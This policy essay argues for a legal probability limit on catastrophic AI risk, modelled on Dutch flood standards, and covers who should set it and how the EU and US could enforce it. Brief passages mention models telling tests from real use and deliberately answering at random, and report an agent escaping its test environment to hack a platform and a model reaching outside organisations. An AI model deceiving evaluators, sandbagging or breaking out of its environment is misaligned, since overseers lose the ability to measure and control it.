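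The essay acknowledges that it compares a whole field's total risk with a single plant's yearly risk, and that it leaves out the benefits of AI. The time period strongly affects which limits AI would meet. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence and a massive investment in safety research would together make extinction 100 to 1,000 times less likely. That would lower a 5% risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, still well above Compton's figure. But if the 5% is spread over a century, the yearly risk would fall to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2 million. Both figures would meet the flood limit, and the lower one would also meet the plant limit. Compton's limit was for a single event, whereas the flood limit applies to each year and so allows a total risk of 0.1% over a century.

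In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues avoid yearly probabilities because they consider estimates for rare disasters too contested. They cite one study which estimated that laboratory accidents cause a pandemic every 560 to 13,000 years. They would call a model intolerable if it raised an attacker's chance of success with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by at least 25 percentage points. For deception, a model would reach their provisional threshold if it could tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They concede that a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random.

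Raman and colleagues write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit can justify them. Below that level, regulators may weigh risks against benefits. Dutch flood law works similarly. It sets a fixed limit on each person's risk and uses cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a standard should be stricter. Raman and colleagues describe their thresholds as conservative, but the one for weapons could allow a very large risk. If ten groups attempted an attack each year, a model could raise each group's chance of success by 24 percentage points, stay under the threshold and add an average of 2.4 successful attacks a year. With the same increase, attempts would have to be rarer than one every 24,000 years for the model to add less than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a successful attack.

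### What the public would accept

Pollsters have asked people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, which is different from asking how much risk they would accept. In the survey for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used a slider to estimate the chance of extinction within a decade or two, rated how serious it would be and said whether AI progress should speed up or slow down. They were not asked what chance they would tolerate. The slider was too coarse to record a strict answer anyway, because its smallest step, 1% over a decade or two, is 50 to 100 times the flood limit.

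*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters may leave AI off that list without being indifferent to the risk or accepting it, because they believe politicians cannot do much about AI or because they have more immediate problems.

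The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, came closest to asking what risk people would accept, in a survey of 2,000 American adults. According to a list of polls kept by PauseAI, another campaign group, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or none ever. This is a clear demand for caution, but it can't be turned into a numerical risk limit, because respondents may have understood "proven safe" to mean anything from a 1 in 100 risk to none at all.

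Asking people directly for an acceptable probability would probably not help, because Prevaes found that they can barely tell such small numbers apart. A survey could instead offer choices, as the survey behind the Dutch value of preventing a death did. It could describe a medical advance, say how many years earlier it would arrive with faster AI development, and ask how much extra risk would be worth it.

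Another approach is to infer what risks people accept from what they do. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces modern thinking about acceptable risk to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who argued that risk analysts must consider public attitudes and values as well as science. Koessler and colleagues list such revealed preferences as one of three main ways to set a limit, alongside copying other industries and cost-benefit analysis. This approach works badly for AI because a person can't lower their own risk from an AI catastrophe by giving up AI, the way they can lower their risk of dying in a crash by giving up driving. More than a billion people use AI, from which we can infer that they find it useful but not that they accept the risk of extinction.

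### How far the comparison with floods holds

In the OECD's account of the discussion with AI developers and other industries, participants raised doubts about copying nuclear and aviation thresholds, for reasons including AI's novelty and its many uses. They also warned against applying the same standard to cybercrime and loss of control, because the evidence for the two differs so much.

These objections mainly concern measuring the risk, not deciding how much risk is too much. The Netherlands also set legal flood probabilities before its engineers could calculate them precisely, but it could expect their methods to improve because each new borehole or trial dike added to what they knew. A limit on AI that nobody can check might give the public a false sense of safety, especially if companies used optimistic estimates to claim they complied.

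The case for strict limits is stronger for AI than for floods in one respect, because nobody can move away from the danger. TU Delft's method allows a higher involuntary risk for people who get some benefit from the activity that causes it, so regular users of AI might have to bear more risk than people who never use it. But extinction would kill both groups, so the stricter limit of 1 in 1,000,000 would have to apply.

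AI might also save lives. About 62 million people die each year, so if the extinction risk from AI were at the flood limit, preventing 1 in 775 of those deaths would offset the 80,000 deaths a year expected from extinction. At a risk of 1% a year, the expected toll would be 80 million, which AI could not offset in that year even by preventing every other death. Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk depends on benefits that continue long after the danger has passed. Offsetting also treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, which leaves out everyone who might have lived later.

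Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators weigh benefits against deaths by setting how much benefit to society is needed to outweigh one expected death. If that amount were $10 million and AI were worth $500 billion a year, the benefit would outweigh 50,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 160,000 yearly chance of extinction. That chance lies between the two Dutch limits, but only because of the assumed values. Ten times the benefit would allow ten times the risk, and the people who received the benefit might not be those who had objected to the danger.

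A national limit does not suit a worldwide hazard. A Dutch limit on AI would leave residents exposed to models developed elsewhere, whereas a dike protects the land behind it whatever other countries do. Countries that applied the FN line only to their own deaths would also set different limits for the same event. If the Netherlands counted only its own 18 million people, the line would allow an extinction probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per year, about 200,000 times the limit if it counted everyone in the world. The limit on each person's risk does not vary in this way because it does not depend on how many other people would die.

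AI may also change other risks to humanity. Suppose a model creates a 2 in 100,000 yearly chance of extinction but helps doctors detect new diseases early. This lowers the yearly chance of extinction from a pandemic from 10 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. The flood limit would forbid the model, although people would be safer with it. A limit on the net change in risk would allow it, but companies could promise speculative benefits to offset real dangers. A regulator could guard against this by counting only demonstrated reductions in risk. If a model makes pandemics or wars more likely, the regulator could add that increase to the model's own risk.

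## Who could set a probability limit for AI and enforce it

Dutch engineers calculated the flood probabilities, but the government and parliament decided which of them became law. No public body has made that kind of decision for frontier AI. Whoever made it would need the authority to choose a level of risk on other people's behalf and a way to keep developers below it.

### Who should choose the number

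For now, AI developers set their own risk limits. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reported that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company itself had set the threshold, chosen how to test for it and decided what to do next. Makers of food and medicines are not allowed to make these decisions about their own products, because they have a stake in the outcome.

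Most experts on AI policy seem to agree that companies should not set risk limits alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) was a joint project of the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and researchers at Oxford. In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 people invited took part, scoring 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

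| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The first statement in the table was the least popular in the survey. Respondents agreed strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

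The support for panels is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 70% of the invitations went to members of an OECD network of AI experts, the sort of people governments would appoint to a panel. Respondents valued advice from academics (1.43) much more than advice from the public (0.66). Voters also can't dismiss a panel that chooses badly. The Delta Committee, also an expert panel, kept its members' disagreement about the right dike height out of its report to the government. A panel is better suited to recommending a limit that a legislature then adopts or changes.

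*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, defends a similar division of work. It draws on Chauncey Starr's view that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the size of a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide whether to accept it. Starr held this view during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000.

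According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies now use talk of an arms race with China to justify taking more risk. If falling behind is the greatest danger, almost any risk from moving fast seems acceptable, and the companies that want to move fast end up deciding how much to accept. Khlaaf and West also think the strategy defeats itself, because armed forces that adopt AI models without the usual safety checks take on security flaws that an adversary can exploit.

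Their evidence is mostly about military uses of AI, and they regard extinction from AI as speculative, though many supporters of a probability limit do not. But their point about authority applies regardless. Even if the race is real, how much danger the public should accept to win it is a political question. Anthropic answered that question alone in February 2026, when the possibility that rivals might carry on led it to drop its language about pausing.

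An international agreement would weaken the arms-race argument, since each country would know that its rivals faced the same limit. Touzet and colleagues point out that in aviation and nuclear power, international bodies write safety standards and national regulators apply them. Little comparable exists for AI so far. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU is pressing for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Governments would have to agree on a number, and none of the main AI powers has yet chosen one at home, so national limits will probably have to come first.

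### The case for leaving the level to developers for now

Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and know it sooner. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that fixed rules for a fast-changing technology can go out of date and lock in poor practice. A probability limit set in law could do similar harm. If nobody can estimate a model's risk to within a factor of a hundred, a strict limit might stop every release or favour the developer with the most optimistic assumptions.

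In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should set the tolerated risk through a democratic process, but that each developer should state its own figure until that happens. A published figure would let outsiders see how much risk a developer already accepts. Developers would also have to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The paper's illustrative figure is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is 3,000 times the legal limit for the Grebbedijk, although some damage to infrastructure would be far less serious than a flood in the Gelderse Vallei.

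Developers' better knowledge of their models is a good reason to let them estimate the risk but a weak reason to let them choose the limit, because knowing how a model works doesn't tell anyone how much danger other people should bear. A stronger reason to let them choose is that the estimates are unreliable, but this only justifies a temporary arrangement. A legislature could require every developer to publish its own limit and the reasoning behind it, then use a few years of these reports to choose a common limit.

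The survey suggests that, in the meantime, such a limit could be used to trigger closer scrutiny of a model. Respondents strongly agreed that exceeding a risk threshold should have this effect (1.49). They were neutral on average about whether it should automatically block deployment (0.00), mainly because they distrusted the risk estimates.

### An alert value and a legal limit

Dutch flood law sets an alert value and a legal limit, and an AI rule could attach a different consequence to each. If a model's estimated risk passed the alert value, outside experts would review it. If the risk passed the legal limit, the developer would have to stop deploying the model.

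This would be harsher than the Dutch system, in which people keep living behind a dike that exceeds its risk limit while the water board takes years to repair it. There is less reason to tolerate excess risk from an AI model, because its developer can withhold it or switch it off. But switching off a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could itself be dangerous, so the limit is easier to apply before release.

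The gap between the alert value and the legal limit must also leave enough time for the review. The Grebbedijk's alert value is 3.3 times stricter than its legal limit. The table shows how much warning the same ratio would give if the risk from a developer's models grew faster than that from an ageing dike.

| Time in which the risk doubles | Warning from a ratio of 3.3 | Ratio needed for one year's warning |
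|---|---|---|
| 27 years (a dike) | 46 years | 1.03 |
| 1 year | 21 months | 2 |
| 6 months | 10 months | 4 |
| 3 months | 5 months | 16 |

Nobody knows how fast the risk from AI is growing, and it may not grow smoothly. A single release that raised the risk tenfold could take it from below the alert value to well above the legal limit without warning. The review would therefore have to start before training, using a forecast of the finished model's capabilities. Campos and colleagues think much of the work can be done that early, including the risk modelling and the choice of safeguards, with only the final measurements left until the model exists. Survey respondents supported checks before deployment (1.46) much more strongly than checks before training (0.46).

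The law would also have to specify which estimate counts. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a model's yearly risk is 1 in 10 million, but see a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. The most likely value is well below a limit of 1 in a million, but the average, weighted by probability, is about 1 in 920,000, just above the limit. Dutch engineers use the average for dikes. If an AI law left the choice open, developers would have an obvious reason to report the most likely value.

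### Dividing a national limit

Dutch law limits the risk for each dike segment but sets no national total. A dangerous AI model is not tied to one place, so it would make more sense to set a total limit first and then divide it.

Suppose a country accepts a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 that AI causes a catastrophe, and ten developers are active there. If their risks are independent and each gets the same share q, the shares must satisfy

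1 − (1 − q)^10 = 1/100,000

which makes q almost exactly 1 in a million. The share would have to cover all of a developer's models together, including those it uses only internally. Otherwise it could multiply its allowance by releasing more models.

The developers' risks are probably not independent, because developers use similar methods and may overlook the same flaws. Shared flaws make the chance of at least one catastrophe smaller than the sum of the shares. If half of each developer's risk came from a flaw common to all ten, that chance would be 5.5 in a million instead of 10. If all of the risk came from the common flaw, it would be 1 in a million. But ten models that fail together could do far more damage than one, so a regulator would be unwise to allow larger shares for this reason.

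Models that are dangerous only in combination cause a worse problem. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. One developer's model raises the chance for the first step to 1 in 100, and a rival's model does the same for the second. Either model alone adds 9 in a million to the chance that the attack succeeds, but an attacker who uses both adds 99 in a million. Neither developer would find this by assessing only its own model. Touzet and colleagues criticise existing work on AI risk for neglecting such dependence between events. The regulator may be the only body that sees enough of every model to estimate this dependence.

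New developers would also push the total risk over the limit. An eleventh developer with a full share would raise the total to about 1 in 91,000, and ten new developers would raise it to 1 in 50,000. The regulator could shrink everyone's share to make room, but then a model that had complied might break the law without having changed. Established companies would also gain a respectable-sounding reason to oppose new competitors. Reserving part of the total from the start would be better. With 30% in reserve, the first ten developers would each get about 1 in 1.4 million.

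Giving every AI developer an equal share of the permitted risk may not be the best choice. Dutch limits vary with the cost of strengthening each dike and the damage a flood would do, and some developers can probably reduce their risk more cheaply than others. Those developers could sell part of their share, as power companies sell permits to emit carbon dioxide. But inspectors can measure emissions, while AI risk has to be estimated, so the market would mostly reward developers for producing low estimates.

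### How a developer could show compliance

One candidate is the safety case, in which a developer argues that its system is safe. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Safety cases spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that companies could follow every design rule without thinking through how a plant might fail.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier model. Its objective is a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence is test results and reports from outside experts. The case covers only the model as the company offers it and allows for a year of improvement in the tools people use with it. After that year, the developer has to write a new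 case.

The sketch is weak where it derives a probability from test results, because no known method of testing could justify a figure as low as 1 in 10 million per year. Buhl and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in older industries, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Khlaaf and West object that AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" without the discipline that goes with it. In older industries, someone first sets a limit, and the safety case then shows that a system meets it in a particular use. They say Google DeepMind's framework instead uses the safety case to set the limit. They also doubt that anyone can show that a model is safe for general use, noting that aviation regulators certify a particular type of aircraft, not vehicles in general. The first objection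 does not apply to the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which begins from a stated probability. The second is harder to answer, because they accept open-ended public use as a valid setting, and a safety case for that setting has to cover everything people might try.

A regulator could instead prescribe the tests and calculations, as the Dutch minister does for dikes. Developers' results would then be comparable, and outsiders could check them more easily. But developers would learn to do well on the prescribed tests, and the regulator would have to keep rewriting them.

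The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which Touzet and colleagues describe, certifies submarines only on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as the measured strength of a hull. It excludes probability estimates because nobody can verify them. Nuclear regulators require a reactor to survive specified accidents however unlikely they are, and its operator also estimates the overall risk. An AI law could similarly require a tested way to shut down every copy of a model under the developer's control, whatever the estimated risk. That would give some protection if the estimate were wrong.

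Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be proven to be zero. Nobody can prove this for current models, so a limit of zero would amount to a ban on any model that might conceivably cause those harms.

In the arrangement proposed for everything else, the developer models the risk, independent experts audit the work, and the regulator compares the result with a limit set in advance. Survey respondents also preferred accredited outsiders (1.28) to the companies (0.79) for checking whether a model exceeds a threshold.

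### Why the estimates would probably be too low

A Dutch water board gets a subsidy when its dike fails an assessment, but an AI developer whose model fails one loses revenue and may lose customers to rivals in the meantime. Survey respondents considered it very likely that companies would play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44).

A team under pressure can underestimate risk without lying. A risk model contains dozens of uncertain inputs, and the team can choose a slightly favourable value for each. If the model multiplies ten inputs and each is 20% too low, the result is about a tenth of what it should be.

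A developer could also shop around for a low risk estimate. Suppose a model's true risk is far above the limit, but experts' estimates vary so much that one team in six puts it below. A developer that commissions five independent teams and submits the lowest estimate has a 60% chance of passing. Requiring developers to register every assessment in advance and publish all the results would prevent this. The regulator could also choose the assessors itself and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that assessors wouldn't depend on pleasing a client.

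Fines are unlikely to outweigh the incentive to release a model early. The maximum fine in the EU is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. If a new model brought in a fifth of the company's revenue, releasing it two months early would bring in more than the largest possible fine. A ban on the model is a much stronger threat, because the company would lose the model's revenue for as long as the ban lasted.

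Regulators can be biased too. Buhl and colleagues warn that reviewing a safety case requires subjective judgement, which leaves room for regulators to favour a company. They also warn that regulators may come to rely on the industry for expertise. A government that sees its AI companies as assets in a race with another country also has reason to accept a low estimate of the risk.

### What the EU can enforce

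The European Commission has the strongest existing powers over general-purpose models, which it has held since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how these powers escalate. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

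The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. But it has started to use those powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received one.

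The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission's spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

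The Commission could use these powers to enforce a numerical limit without much new law. When a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer could therefore promise to keep its estimated risk below a stated probability, and the Commission could hold it to that. To set one limit for every developer, the EU would probably have to revise either the act or its code of practice, which lets each signatory choose its own criteria.

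Checking the estimates would be harder. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation to increase the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. Uuk summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as reported test results. Unless the EU can do this, a company could comply with a numerical limit simply by reporting a low number.

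### State laws and federal powers in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three states licenses models before release.

California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework. If a developer wrote a maximum probability into its framework, the state could fine it for exceeding that limit. But the law gives developers no reason to include a limit, and a developer that did could later raise it as long as it published the change and its reasons. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in applying the law to matter well beyond the state.

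New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If the Illinois legislature added a probability limit, its law would be the most useful of the three for enforcing one, because auditors are well placed to check risk estimates. For now, auditors can only check whether a company follows the law and keeps its promises.

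Federal powers are less settled. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

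Officials could compare a model's estimated risk with a limit during those 30 days, but a voluntary framework gives them no power to act on the result. Export controls do give them that power, and a licence could in principle include a numerical condition. But export controls are an awkward basis for a risk limit, because they are meant to control what foreigners can obtain, while a risk limit is also meant to protect people at home. The episode shows that a government can take a leading model off the market within days. Under a legal limit, the government would have to state in advance how much risk justifies doing so.

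### The bills before Congress

A probability limit would fit most naturally in a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. By Mills' account, the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Congress could tell the board to propose a limit and revise it every few years, much as the Dutch minister reviews the flood standards. The penalty is modest, since a year-long violation would cost at most about $91 million.

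Other senators have discussed a "duty of care". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could stop unsafe releases and that the draft would override state AI laws. A probability limit could define "reasonable". Without one, officials and courts would have to decide case by case how much risk is acceptable, and a company could not know the answer before it built the model.

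A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed it without setting a probability limit, states might be unable to set one during those years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

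Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Their majorities may make a stricter law more likely, but President Trump could still veto it.

### Models from abroad and open weights

A country can apply its limit to foreign developers that want to sell there. The EU's existing rules already cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. The threat of exclusion works best in a large market, because developers might stop offering their models in a small country that demanded a strict limit.

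Excluding a model from the EU market also does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker in another country can still use it to harm people in the EU. If foreign models that never enter the market added 5 in a million to the yearly risk, a regulator with a total limit of 10 in a million would have only 5 in a million left to divide among the developers it controls. If the foreign models added more than 10 in a million, no domestic rule could keep the total within the limit. A national law can limit only the risk that its own market adds, so limiting the total risk would require an agreement that covers all the main developers.

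A recall would not fully withdraw a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, people can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model on their own computers, even after a recall takes down the official download.

The alert value is then almost useless, because reviewers who discover a problem after release can't fix it. The developer would have to show before publication that the model will stay within the limit for as long as people might use it. Suppose the limit is 1 in a million per year, and better tools double the risk from a published model every year. The model would have to start at 1 in 16 million to still comply in the fifth year. A company that keeps its weights private could start at 1 in a million and withdraw the model before the risk rose. The safety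 case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for one year of improvement and then requires a new case, which doesn't work for a model that nobody can withdraw.

Better defences could partly offset this. For example, companies might repair the software flaws that an older model can find, which would reduce that model's risk over time. But the developer would have to predict this when it published the weights.

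Survey respondents from the private sector tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while the others tended to support them (0.52). A separate threshold may not be necessary if the law applies the same yearly limit to every model and counts all the years in which people can use it. Open models would still face a stricter test at release, so some developers would keep their weights private. Independent researchers could then no longer examine those models as closely, and the regulator would lose one of the few checks on a developer's own estimate.
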